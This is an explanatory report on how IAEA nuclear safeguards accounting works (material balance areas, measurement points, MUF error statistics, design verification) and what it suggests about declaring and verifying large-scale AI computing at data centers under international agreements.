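# Material balance areas, design verification and data centers as accounting units for AI compute

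## Nuclear safeguards, AI data centers and the question of what to count

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organization based in Vienna, and its statute came into force in July 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear energy and sends inspectors to reactors, enrichment plants and nuclear stores around the world. Much of the inspection work resembles bookkeeping. A state reports what uranium, plutonium and thorium it holds and where, plant operators keep accounts of what arrives and leaves, and inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself.

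Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have asked whether states could treat computing power in a similar way. Developing the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and those chips sit in large buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. If states agreed to limit this work, or only to report it to one another, they would first have to decide whether a declaration describes a chip, a rack of chips, a whole site, or something that is not a place. The choice of accounting unit determines who files the declaration and what an inspector must examine to check it.

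### What a state declares to the IAEA

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every party except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The five have voluntarily offered to accept narrower safeguards. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that a state with a comprehensive agreement accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere else. "Nuclear material" includes plutonium, uranium-233, enriched, natural and depleted uranium, and thorium, but not unprocessed ore.

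The state first reports all the nuclear material it holds, then reports changes in the inventory, periodic material balances and transfers across its borders. It also sends the IAEA design information about each facility, and inspectors verify this information on site. For accounting purposes, each facility consists of one or more material balance areas, which are zones where every transfer in or out can be determined. States with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of the detailed procedures.

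In nuclear safeguards, "facility" is a legal term. It covers reactors, fuel fabrication plants, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and separate stores by type, along with any other location that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. This unit weights materials differently. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 400 kilograms at 5 percent enrichment equal one effective kilogram (400 × 0.05² = 1). Ten tonnes of natural uranium or twenty tonnes of thorium also equal one effective kilogram. A hospital or university below the threshold is a "location outside facilities" and has lighter duties.

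An agreement on AI would need a rule of this kind, but none has been agreed. The rule would have to set a threshold for how much computing power makes a building a declarable site. It would probably also have to weight chips by performance, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

"Declared" means reported by the state. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors affirmed that inspectors must verify that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that it accurately describes the material it lists, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the state should have listed. Completeness is much harder to check. The IAEA acknowledges that comprehensive agreements gave it the authority to look for undeclared material but few tools for doing so. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that adopt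 it. The IAEA now has three objectives in every state with a comprehensive agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Accounting helps most with the first. Even if the accounts balance perfectly at every declared plant, they can't show whether an undeclared plant exists, and the same would be true of data centers.

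### An AI data center from the chip outward

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). It is mounted on a module that fits in two hands and draws roughly a kilowatt. Operators install the chips in servers, which are metal chassis that also hold ordinary processors, memory and network cards. They then slide the servers into racks, which are cabinets about two meters tall.

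A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of chips joined by very fast links, so that software can use them almost as one machine. It may fill a single rack. Nvidia's NVL72, introduced in 2024, puts 72 GPUs in one rack that draws about 120 kilowatts. Google uses "pod" for larger groups of thousands of TPUs. The levels above the rack come from real estate and electrical engineering. The figures below are rough and change with each generation of chips.

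| Level | What it is | AI chips | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One specialized processor | 1 | About 1 kW |
| Server | Chassis with chips, ordinary processors and network cards | Often 4 to 8 | 5 to 15 kW |
| Pod | Chips on very fast shared links, sometimes one rack | Dozens to hundreds | 100 kW and up |
| Data hall | Room of racks with its own power and cooling supply | Thousands | Several MW to tens of MW |
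| Building | One or more data halls under one roof | Thousands to tens of thousands | Tens of MW, sometimes over 100 |
| Campus | Several buildings on one site, usually sharing a grid connection | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 100 MW to over 1 GW |

A cloud region does not fit in the table because it is a commercial grouping. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other providers sell computing by region, which is a named set of data centers in one geographic area. A customer who rents chips in a region does not normally learn which building the chips are in. One region can include several campuses, and some of the buildings may belong to a landlord rather than the provider.

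Electricity reaches a large site from the grid at high voltage, and transformers at a substation step it down. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for some minutes, long enough for diesel or gas generators to start. Some newer sites also have gas turbines that run all the time, so the grid connection alone does not show how much power the site has. The power that the computing equipment draws is called the IT load. Cooling and electrical losses add about a tenth to it at the most efficient sites and half or more at many older ones. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. Fans or liquid loops carry the heat away from the chips, and chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers release it outside the building.

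These quantities constrain one another, so they can help check a declaration. At 120 kilowatts a rack, a data hall with 10 megawatts of IT load can run about 83 NVL72 racks, or some 6,000 chips. If an operator declared only 2,000 such chips in that hall, the difference would need an explanation. It might be an innocent one, since operators build with room to grow and fill halls with other equipment too.

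The interconnect carries data between chips inside the site, and the uplink is the optical fiber that connects the site to the outside world. The interconnect is fastest within a pod. Links between pods are still very fast, but they typically give each chip less than a tenth of the capacity it has within its pod. All the chips share the uplink, so each chip's portion of it is far smaller still.

Training produces an AI model. Many chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks, and the same chips can usually do either.

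### What a declaration of computing would have to cover

Uranium accounting tracks a stock of material that moves and changes form. AI chips are also a stock, but most proposed rules concern what the chips do. A chip looks the same after three months of training a forbidden model as it does after three months of serving a chatbot. A useful measure of activity is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days supply 21.6 million chip-hours, but a verifier who knew that figure would still not know what the operator had used them for.

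*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of large-scale computing into three tasks that resemble the IAEA's objectives. Large-scale here means thousands of AI chips in use for several months. A verifier would have to confirm that declared uses comply with the rules, that known data centers have no unreported uses, and that no one is hiding other data centers or large scattered collections of chips. "Declared" here means self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps models, data and code confidential.

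There is some agreement on why computing power is the natural thing to declare. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent a United Nations position, notes that computing hardware is physical, countable and hard to hide in large amounts, and that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. The Board lists the number of chips, their energy consumption and their location among the things a verifier could track. It also believes that verifying the amount of computing and its division between training and inference is possible now or will be soon. Verifying the division is more ambitious because it requires checking what the chips did.

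Other researchers are more cautious about that kind of claim. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. They judged that states could not verify rules on data center computations with the means then available, but could after about five years of serious effort. That effort would include special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic experts expect the hardware to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others consider it impossible.

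Secrecy limits what states will declare about their data centers. Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI, companies guard their models, and even a site's location or capacity can reveal information a state wants to keep secret. Adding detail to a declaration makes it easier to check, but also makes governments less likely to sign it.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no known agreement in force between states limits large-scale AI computing or requires them to report it to one another. Governments have, however, begun to build institutions for AI more generally. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Stan (2026) in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders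 of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

Pressure has also come from inside the industry. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually drew 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities ahead of human understanding and control, and wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan whose last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, and identified verifying compliance as a serious difficulty. In November, Amodei's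 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for frontier AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, although Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. The November principles are addressed to lawmakers and companies, and the July letter does not specify what an international system should count. But any pacing arrangement that included a rival state would need some way to check that state's compliance.

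### Four answers to what to count

One camp would count individual chips, tracking each one in a register from factory to scrapyard. Another would count racks or pods, treating a group of tightly linked chips as a single item to declare and monitor. A third, the closest to nuclear practice, would count data centers or campuses. The state would declare each site and its capacity, and the verifier would account for the computing done inside its boundary. The last camp would not use facilities as the unit and would instead account for something without a fixed location, such as a training run, wherever its chips are.

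## How nuclear facilities are divided into material balance areas

States declare facilities to the IAEA, but the agency keeps its accounts at a finer level, the material balance area (MBA). Each MBA has its own ledger, stocktaking and reports. Anyone who wants states to account for AI computing by data center or campus would also have to decide how much to put inside one boundary, a choice nuclear inspectors have faced since the 1970s.

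### Areas, measurement points and strategic points

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for comprehensive safeguards agreements and contains the rules for material balance areas (MBAs). It defines an MBA as an area in or outside a facility where the amount of nuclear material in each transfer into or out of the area can be determined. The physical inventory, meaning all the nuclear material on hand at a given time, must also be determinable "when necessary, in accordance with specified procedures". The definition has no requirements for size, walls or ownership, so an MBA can be a room, a whole plant or several separate sites.

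A key measurement point (KMP) is a place where nuclear material is in a measurable form, so that the operator and inspectors can determine how much is moving or in stock. Enrichment plants, for example, process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which is much easier to weigh in a cylinder than while it moves through the pipework. Flow KMPs are located where material enters, leaves or moves between stages, and inventory KMPs where it is kept, usually in stores.

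The IAEA selects strategic points while it examines the plant's design. Together, they must provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. They can include KMPs and also places where inspectors need only a camera or a seal. On a routine inspection, inspectors have access only to the strategic points and the accounting records. Until these points are listed, inspectors may go wherever the state's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material.

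The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) repeats all three definitions unchanged and also distinguishes item facilities from bulk handling facilities, a difference that affects every layout. In item facilities, such as most reactors, all the material stays in discrete objects that nobody opens, so inspectors can count them, read their serial numbers and check that they are intact. In bulk handling facilities, such as enrichment and fuel fabrication plants, the material is loose powder, liquid or gas. Operators can split it, combine it and change its chemical form, so inspectors have to weigh, sample and analyze it.

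### How the IAEA draws the boundaries

Operators usually have their own accounting areas, which they describe in the design information that the state submits. For example, the IAEA (2002) asks in its questionnaire for reprocessing plants for a flow sheet that marks accountability areas and measurement points. The agency then determines the MBAs for its own accounts, and these MBAs need not match the operator's areas. Paragraph 46(b) of INFCIRC/153 sets four criteria for determining them.

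The size of an area should depend on how accurately the operator can establish the material balance there. In practice, size refers more to the quantity of material the account covers than to floor space. A large area is acceptable if measurements are very good or the material comes in countable items, but if measurements are poor, a large loss can go undetected, as the worked example below shows.

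The agency should also use containment and surveillance. Containment means structures that make undetected access difficult, such as walls, tanks and sealed containers, and surveillance means observation by people or instruments. Suppose a store has one loading door and four hatches. If inspectors seal the hatches and point a camera at the door, they can concentrate their measurements at the door and still be fairly confident that they have seen every transfer. Without the seals, material could leave through a hatch unmeasured, and the account could be wrong even if the scale at the door were perfect. INFCIRC/153 elsewhere recommends using containment to define areas because it saves money, and the IAEA's design guides advise builders to keep openings few for the same reason.

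The IAEA may also combine several areas, at one facility or at different sites, into a single MBA if it can still verify what it needs to. It describes a common case, the "catch-all" MBA, which covers many small users of nuclear material across a state. Each location is often a KMP within the area, so the records still show where the material is, although the state draws up only one balance. This works because the quantities are small, and it would be a poor way to account for ten large plants.

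Under the last criterion, the agency may, at the state's request, draw a special MBA around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then concentrate on the material entering and leaving the step and need to see less of the equipment inside. The special MBA must still meet the definition of an MBA, so it must be possible to determine how much material it contains.

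Centrifuge designs are closely guarded, and the IAEA's guide to enrichment plants cites the special area as one way to protect sensitive information. A balance at the boundary can show that the declared uranium went in and came out, but not whether the operator also fed in undeclared uranium and removed the product by another route, or briefly ran the machines to make highly enriched uranium. The model approach for centrifuge plants therefore gives inspectors occasional unannounced access to the centrifuge halls, where they look for rearranged piping, new valves and new places to withdraw gas, and measure the uranium in the pipes. Operators can set fixed inspection routes and put up visual barriers, as long as inspectors can still see the piping they need to check. A company training an unreleased AI model would want similar protection for its data hall, and a verifier would face a similar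 problem, because much of what matters to the verifier would happen inside the hall.

### A light-water reactor as a single area

A light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, uses ordinary water to cool its fuel. The fuel arrives as assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods full of uranium pellets. They go into a fresh fuel store, then into the reactor core, and after some years into a pool of water to cool. From there they may go to dry storage or leave the site.

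The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* sets out a simple reactor layout with one material balance area, four flow key measurement points (KMPs) and three inventory KMPs. Reactors generally have inventory KMPs at the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel store, where fuel stays for long periods. Flow KMPs 1 and 4 are at the facility boundary and record assemblies that enter or leave. The other two cover movements inside the plant, which typically include the transfer of fresh fuel into the core and used fuel out of it.

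Inspectors can easily count fuel in the fresh fuel store but cannot count it in a running core, so they rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has opened the reactor since they last checked it. Many reactors now run for about 18 months between refuelings, so the core stays closed throughout some calendar years. In those years, the IAEA verifies the fuel elsewhere in the plant and accepts the sealed core based on its last known loading. It checks the core's contents when the core is next opened.

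The material also changes in the core, where some of the uranium undergoes fission and some turns into plutonium. The state has to report both changes, which the accounts record as "nuclear loss" and "nuclear production". Operators calculate them from the reactor's heat output and other operating data. It is difficult to calculate the contents of used fuel accurately, but measuring them is even harder. The accounts therefore give an exact number of fuel assemblies but a much less exact figure for what they contain. AI chips pose the same problem, because counting them does not show what they have been used for.

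If a reactor has equipment to take fuel assemblies apart and replace individual rods, inspectors can no longer treat an assembly as a sealed item, because an operator could replace a rod with a dummy without changing the count. Inspectors therefore want to know whether a reactor has this equipment, and they use radiation measurements as well as serial numbers to detect substitution.

### A fuel fabrication plant as three areas

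A fabrication plant turns uranium into fuel assemblies for reactors. Workers convert the incoming uranium to oxide powder, press the powder into pellets, bake and grind the pellets, load them into rods and bundle the rods into assemblies. The uranium arrives in containers and leaves in assemblies, but the plant handles it loose in between.

Some plants have three material balance areas (MBAs): a receiving store (MBA-1), a process area (MBA-2) and a product store (MBA-3). The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* gives an example with six key measurement points.

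| KMP | Material that inspectors can measure there |
|---|---|
| 1 | Feed arriving at the plant, and any feed that the plant ships out again |
| 2 | Feed moving from the receiving store to the process area |
| 3 | Fuel moving from the process area to the product store |
| 4 | Finished fuel leaving the plant |
| 5 | High-grade nuclear material arriving or leaving, if the plant handles any |
| 6 | Solid waste and laboratory samples |

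Inventory key measurement points are generally in the storage areas. The two stores hold only discrete items, so inspectors can check them largely by counting. Most of the difficult measurements are in the process area. Grinding produces scrap, some of which goes back into the process, and powder settles in machines and ducts, where it is very difficult to measure. Operators often clean out the equipment when they switch between enrichment levels. If they clean it poorly, the leftover powder distorts the next stocktaking.

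The division also separates two kinds of discrepancy. Suppose a supplier reports shipping a drum with 100 kilograms of material, but the plant measures 95. The 5 kilograms are a shipper/receiver difference, which may come from a badly calibrated scale at the supplier's site. A receiving store with its own account keeps this difference apart from any loss during pressing and grinding. A single MBA for the whole plant, instead of three, can also separate the two discrepancies if it has enough KMPs.

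The IAEA suggests that an enrichment plant might designate one MBA for receipts and shipments, one for material in process, one for laboratory and weighing work, and one for waste and other material. Far more uranium passes through such a plant in a year than is inside the machines at any moment, so inspectors concentrate on the cylinders that arrive and leave. They aim to have every cylinder available for checking and to verify at least 20 percent of the flow, selected at random.

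Enrichment plants need two balances, one for total uranium and one for uranium-235, the isotope they concentrate. If an operator replaced 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent with 100 kilograms of depleted uranium at 0.25 percent, the balance for total uranium would show no loss, but the balance for uranium-235 would be 3.75 kilograms short.

### Facility attachments and reports

The safeguards agreement contains only general rules. The details are in a set of documents called the subsidiary arrangements, which have a general part for matters common to the whole state, such as points of contact and report formats, and a facility attachment for each plant. After the agency examines a plant's design, it enters the results in that plant's attachment, including the MBAs, the KMPs and the other strategic points. The arrangements also specify which records the operator must keep for each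 area and how large a suspected loss must be before the state has to report it at once.

Under INFCIRC/153, the state and the IAEA should try to bring these arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement taking effect. They can later change the arrangements by mutual consent without amending the agreement, so they can redraw the material balance areas if a plant adds a production line or rearranges its stores.

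The operator records inventory changes separately for each MBA, and the state sends the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month. If a plant moves a drum from its receiving store to its process area on March 3, the report is due by April 30. It lists the batch and the areas that sent and received the drum. The IAEA can compare the reports from both areas for each transfer, including transfers between plants and across borders, and look for shipments that never arrived.

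The state has 30 days to send a material balance report after the operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year. The report starts with the opening inventory, then adds increases and subtracts decreases to give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there. After adjusting the book inventory for shipper/receiver differences, the report gives the difference between it and the physical inventory. The state sends the report with a list of every batch on hand.

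The IAEA also reports its findings by MBA. Twice a year it sends the state a statement of each area's book inventory. After verifying a physical inventory, it reports how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. The boundaries of MBAs therefore affect what the agency can conclude as well as how the operator keeps its books.

### The balance and its margin of error

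The difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The IAEA calculates it for one area over the period between two physical inventories:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Here, "receipts" means all increases, including plutonium that forms in a reactor, and "shipments" means all decreases, including waste that the operator measures and discards. A positive result is an apparent loss, and a negative result is an apparent gain. In an area that holds only items, the result should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a bulk area, a result of exactly zero would be a coincidence, because every scale and chemical analysis has some error.

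Take a process area that starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 2,000, ships 1,990 and has 508 left at the end. Then:

MUF = 500 + 2,000 − 1,990 − 508 = 2 kg

Whether 2 kilograms is worrying depends on the measurements. Suppose the total for each flow has a standard error of 0.2 percent. This is 4 kilograms for receipts and 3.98 for shipments. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

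√(4² + 3.98²) ≈ 5.6 kg

The missing 2 kilograms are about a third of one standard error. If nobody had taken anything, a discrepancy at least this large, in either direction, would still occur in about seven years out of ten. The result also does not prove that nothing was taken, because a real loss of 10 kilograms would appear as a loss of 2 or less about 8 percent of the time. Adding a 0.2 percent error for each of the two stock figures raises the standard error only slightly, to 5.8 kilograms, because the stocks are much smaller than the flows.

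The example assumes that the error affects a whole year's flow in the same direction, as it would with a badly calibrated scale. If the 2,000 kilograms arrived in 100 drums of 20 kilograms, and the weight of each drum instead had an independent random error of 0.2 percent, most of the errors would cancel and the total would be off by only about 0.4 kilograms. Frequent weighing reduces the effect of random errors but not of a bias that every weighing shares. Such a bias would also largely cancel if one scale weighed everything in and everything out, but fabrication plants receive uranium in one form and ship it in another, so they need different methods to measure each.

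A plant that handled ten times as much material with the same instruments would have a standard error of about 56 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 19 kilograms in the smaller plant and 186 in the larger one. For comparison, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one nuclear explosive. The same scaling would apply to electricity or computing meters at the edge of a data center if their errors were a fixed percentage of the flow.

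The accuracy assumed in the example, where the whole balance has an uncertainty of 0.28 percent of receipts, is realistic for uranium plants. The IAEA lists values from the 1970s for the uncertainty that plants should be able to achieve when they close a balance: 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication, 0.5 percent for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. The values for separate scrap and waste stores are much higher, at 4 and 25 percent respectively. At 1 percent, a reprocessing plant that separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms on its annual balance. Accounting alone could not detect the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs, which is one reason inspectors also use seals, cameras and process monitoring at such plants.

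### What splitting an area gains and costs

Splitting the larger plant into several MBAs helps most if it has parallel production lines. If it had ten lines, each with its own instruments and a tenth of the flow, and each line were a separate MBA, the uncertainty in each material balance would be 5.6 kilograms. Inspectors would then have a good chance of noticing a loss of 19 kilograms from any one line. If the whole plant were a single MBA, the same loss would be well within the margin of error.

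A thief could still take 2 kilograms from each of the ten lines, or 20 kilograms in total, without making any single balance look unusual. Inspectors can add the balances together, but the combined uncertainty would be about 18 kilograms even if the instruments' errors were independent. If all ten lines relied on the same faulty calibration standard, the uncertainty would return to 56 kilograms. Small areas are therefore good for detecting a loss from one line but much less useful when the loss is spread across many.

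Dividing a plant into successive stages improves accuracy less. If all 2,000 kilograms pass through powder production and then pellet pressing, each stage has the full flow and an uncertainty of about 5.6 kilograms. With an added measurement between the stages, the operator can tell roughly where a loss occurred, but neither balance is more precise than the original. The benefit is greater when the new boundary falls where the material is already in countable form. The three-area fabrication plant is divided this way. Every item in its two stores should be accounted for, and only the process area has an uncertain balance.

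Operators can also divide the account by time. With monthly balances, the smaller plant's flow in each period would be about 167 kilograms, and the flow error would be less than half a kilogram. Most of the uncertainty would then come from measuring the stock. With an error of 0.2 percent on opening and closing stocks of about 500 kilograms each, the total monthly uncertainty would be about 1.5 kilograms. Inspectors would learn of a large loss within weeks instead of up to a year later. A slow loss would be harder to catch, because a persistent calibration error would accumulate along with it from month to month. The operator would also have to take stock twelve times a year, and enrichment plants cannot economically stop for this even once. One alternative is near real time accountancy, in which the operator continuously updates detailed records and estimates the material inside the equipment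 when it can't be measured.

More areas also mean more instruments to calibrate, more transfers to record and more reports to reconcile. They do not entitle the agency to more inspection, because INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspections by facility. The maximum for a reactor is 50 person-days a year. For a plant that makes low-enriched fuel, it is 100 person-days plus 0.4 person-days for each effective kilogram of inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger. A plant that processed 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 percent enrichment would handle 800 effective kilograms, so its cap would be 420 person-days. The cap does not depend on the number of MBAs, so each additional boundary leaves inspectors with less time for the others.

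## How the IAEA verifies a facility's design and detects later changes

Material balance areas depend on an accurate description of the plant, because material can pass uncounted through any pipe or door that the description omits. The IAEA therefore collects design information on each facility's purpose, layout, capacity, material flows and accounting procedures, then sends inspectors to check it against the building. These checks, called design information verification (DIV), can begin before any nuclear material arrives and continue until the plant can no longer run, which for a power reactor may be more than sixty years later.

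### What the questionnaire asks

States submit design information on standard IAEA forms, with a different form for each type of facility. The United Kingdom left Euratom, the European nuclear community, in 2020 but kept using its format, and began moving to the IAEA forms in July 2026. The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), publishes the blank forms. ONR's *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) has 59 questions.

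| Part of the form | Questions | Examples of what the operator provides |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 1–12 | Owner, purpose, status, construction dates, site maps |
| Reactor data | 13–21 | Heat output, reactor type, refueling method, coolant |
| Nuclear material | 22–32 | Enrichment, weight and structure of the fuel, means of identifying it |
| Material flow | 33–39 | Flowsheet, normal stocks, refueling intervals |
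| Handling | 40–51 | Store capacity, transfer machines, drawings of the core and vessel |
| Coolant | 52 | Diagram with flow rates, temperatures and pressures |
| Protection and safety | 53–54 | Physical protection, safety rules for inspectors |
| Accountancy and control | 55–57 | Ledgers, stocktaking methods, details of each measurement point |
| After operation | 58–59 | Decommissioning dates and plan |

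Some of these details determine which safeguards will work. Inspectors can seal the core between refuelings only if the reactor shuts down to refuel. If it refuels at full power, they need instruments that count fuel as it leaves the core. The operator must also state whether workers can exchange single rods within an assembly, since this affects whether inspectors can rely on counting assemblies.

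Heat output matters because it limits how much plutonium a reactor can make. A heavy-water research reactor with natural uranium fuel produces roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. At 40 megawatts, with the equivalent of 250 days a year at full power, it would make:

40 × 250 × 0.9 = 9,000 grams, or 9 kg

That is slightly more than the IAEA's 8-kilogram benchmark for one nuclear explosive. If the operator declared only 20 megawatts, the calculated figure would be half as large.

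Inspectors can check the declared output against the cooling system. The heat that the coolant carries away equals its mass flow times its specific heat times its rise in temperature. It takes about 4.2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius, so if the coolant warms by 20 degrees, a 40-megawatt core needs a flow of:

40,000 ÷ (4.2 × 20) ≈ 476 kg per second

A rise of 30 degrees at the same flow would mean the reactor was producing 60 megawatts. Pumps and pipes much larger than the declared output requires would also raise questions, although engineers build in spare capacity. The IAEA has installed its own flow and temperature monitors on the cooling circuits of some large research reactors.

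The longest question, number 57, has fifteen parts for each measurement point, including the sampling equipment, the accuracy of measurements and how often the operator calibrates the instruments. The simple reactor layout described earlier has seven key measurement points, so its operator could have to give 105 answers.

### When the information is due

INFCIRC/153 requires states to provide design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility. The precise deadline is in Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements. The original 1976 version normally set the deadline at 180 days before the first material arrived.

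A state could therefore build an entire enrichment plant before it had to tell the IAEA. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly building enrichment plants. One, at Ash Sharqat, was unfinished, so Iraq could argue that its declaration was not yet due. An IAEA paper that year on "the provision and use of design information" proposed earlier reporting, and the Board of Governors approved the change in February 1992. States then had to accept the modified Code 3.1 in their own subsidiary arrangements.

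The British regulations have the same three stages, with slightly earlier deadlines for two of them.

| Declaration | Original Code 3.1 (1976) | Modified Code 3.1 (1992) | UK rules for operators (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | No fixed deadline | As soon as the state decides to build or authorizes construction | As soon as someone takes that decision |
| Design for construction | No fixed deadline | 180 days before construction starts | 200 days before construction starts |
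| Plant as built | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | 200 days before nuclear material arrives |

Suppose a government decides on January 1, 2027, to build a research reactor, starts construction two years later and receives the first fuel on January 1, 2034. Under the original code, the IAEA might learn of the reactor only in July 2033. Under the modified code, it would learn of it in January 2027, which would give it six and a half more years to prepare. It would then receive a fuller design by July 2028 and the as-built version by July 2033.

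The earlier deadline also makes secret construction easier to challenge. If satellite images reveal a half-built enrichment plant that the state has not declared, the state is already in breach of the modified code. Under the original code, it could say it had planned to declare the plant later, and the IAEA would struggle to prove otherwise.

Planning for safeguards early also benefits the builder, because moving a wall or adding a cable duct for a camera costs much less on a drawing than in a finished plant. ONR advises its inspectors that discussing safeguards early can reduce the cost of inspections and the risks to a project's budget and schedule.

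### Checks during construction and commissioning

The UK has its own inspectors, and the IAEA inspects only the British plants it selects. But ONR's 2026 guide for its inspectors follows the same phases of a facility's life as IAEA guidance. During construction, inspectors concentrate on features they may not be able to reach later. They might check a storage vault before its roof goes on, or a pipe before workers close the shielding around it.

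Inspectors first check the questionnaire for gaps and inconsistencies. They then walk through the plant with the floor plans, trace the routes that nuclear material will take, and look for the declared storage places and measuring equipment. They also compare the equipment's physical capacity with the declared throughput. If something does not match, ONR's inspectors first try to resolve it with the operator, because out-of-date drawings are common on large building projects.

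During commissioning, the testing period before normal operation, inspectors can check a facility's measuring systems as well as its layout. In a reprocessing plant, for example, the operator often calculates how much plutonium solution a tank holds from the liquid's level and density. Inspectors can watch workers add known amounts of water to the empty tank and record the level after each addition. They later use these records to convert level readings into volumes.

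The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, was a particularly large job to verify. It has many heavily shielded rooms, called cells, and radiation would make much of the equipment inaccessible once workers introduced spent fuel in 2006. The IAEA used a three-dimensional laser scanner from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to record cells while people could still enter them. The scanner sweeps a beam around a room, measures the distance to each surface it hits, and builds a model from millions of points. Software can compare the model with the design or a later scan and highlight a pipe that someone has added or moved.

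Comparing scans is much faster and more reliable than comparing photographs by eye in a room full of pipes. But the scanner records only surfaces in its line of sight, so it can't show what flows through a pipe or what lies behind a wall. Repeating the scan is also difficult once a cell is too radioactive to enter, so inspectors then rely more on seals, cameras and measurements of the solutions in the tanks.

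### Checks on a running plant

The IAEA has the right to verify design information throughout a facility's life, at any stage of construction and whether or not the plant holds nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 treats these visits separately from routine inspections, so the rule that limits routine inspectors to strategic points does not apply. The IAEA normally has to give at least a week's notice. That may be long enough to disguise a small change, but not to remove a production line.

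The IAEA re-examines the design information for an operating plant at least once a year, often around the annual stocktaking. Worldwide, it carries out several hundred design verifications a year, compared with roughly 2,000 inspections. Inspectors also notice design changes during their other work. They found the most serious recent example during an unannounced inspection at Fordow in Iran.

Maintenance needs particular attention because it gives an operator an ordinary reason to open equipment, bring in parts and interrupt surveillance. ONR's guide recommends checking whether the work matched the declared plan and whether it changed the function or capacity of essential equipment. It also recommends checking whether the operator kept control of the nuclear material throughout and whether the accounting procedures still suit the altered plant, since even an innocent modification can make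 an old measurement method useless.

### Which changes need a new declaration

The UK Government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), an early draft of the rules the UK revised that year, would have required an operator to declare a plant almost as if it were new when any design change altered its purpose or type, the category of its nuclear material, its design capacity or its maximum inventory. The draft called the result a "repurposed facility". The operator would have had to declare the change as soon as it decided to make it, and then submit two more sets of design information.

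ONR objected to this definition in October 2025. It wanted "repurposed" to mean only a change of facility type and warned that the other triggers were unclear and could burden operators. Some operators also asked what the word meant, because failure to declare would be an offence. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Nuclear Safeguards* (2026), the government's response to the consultation, accepted ONR's interpretation. Its examples are a fuel fabrication plant that becomes a store and a store that becomes a waste processing plant.

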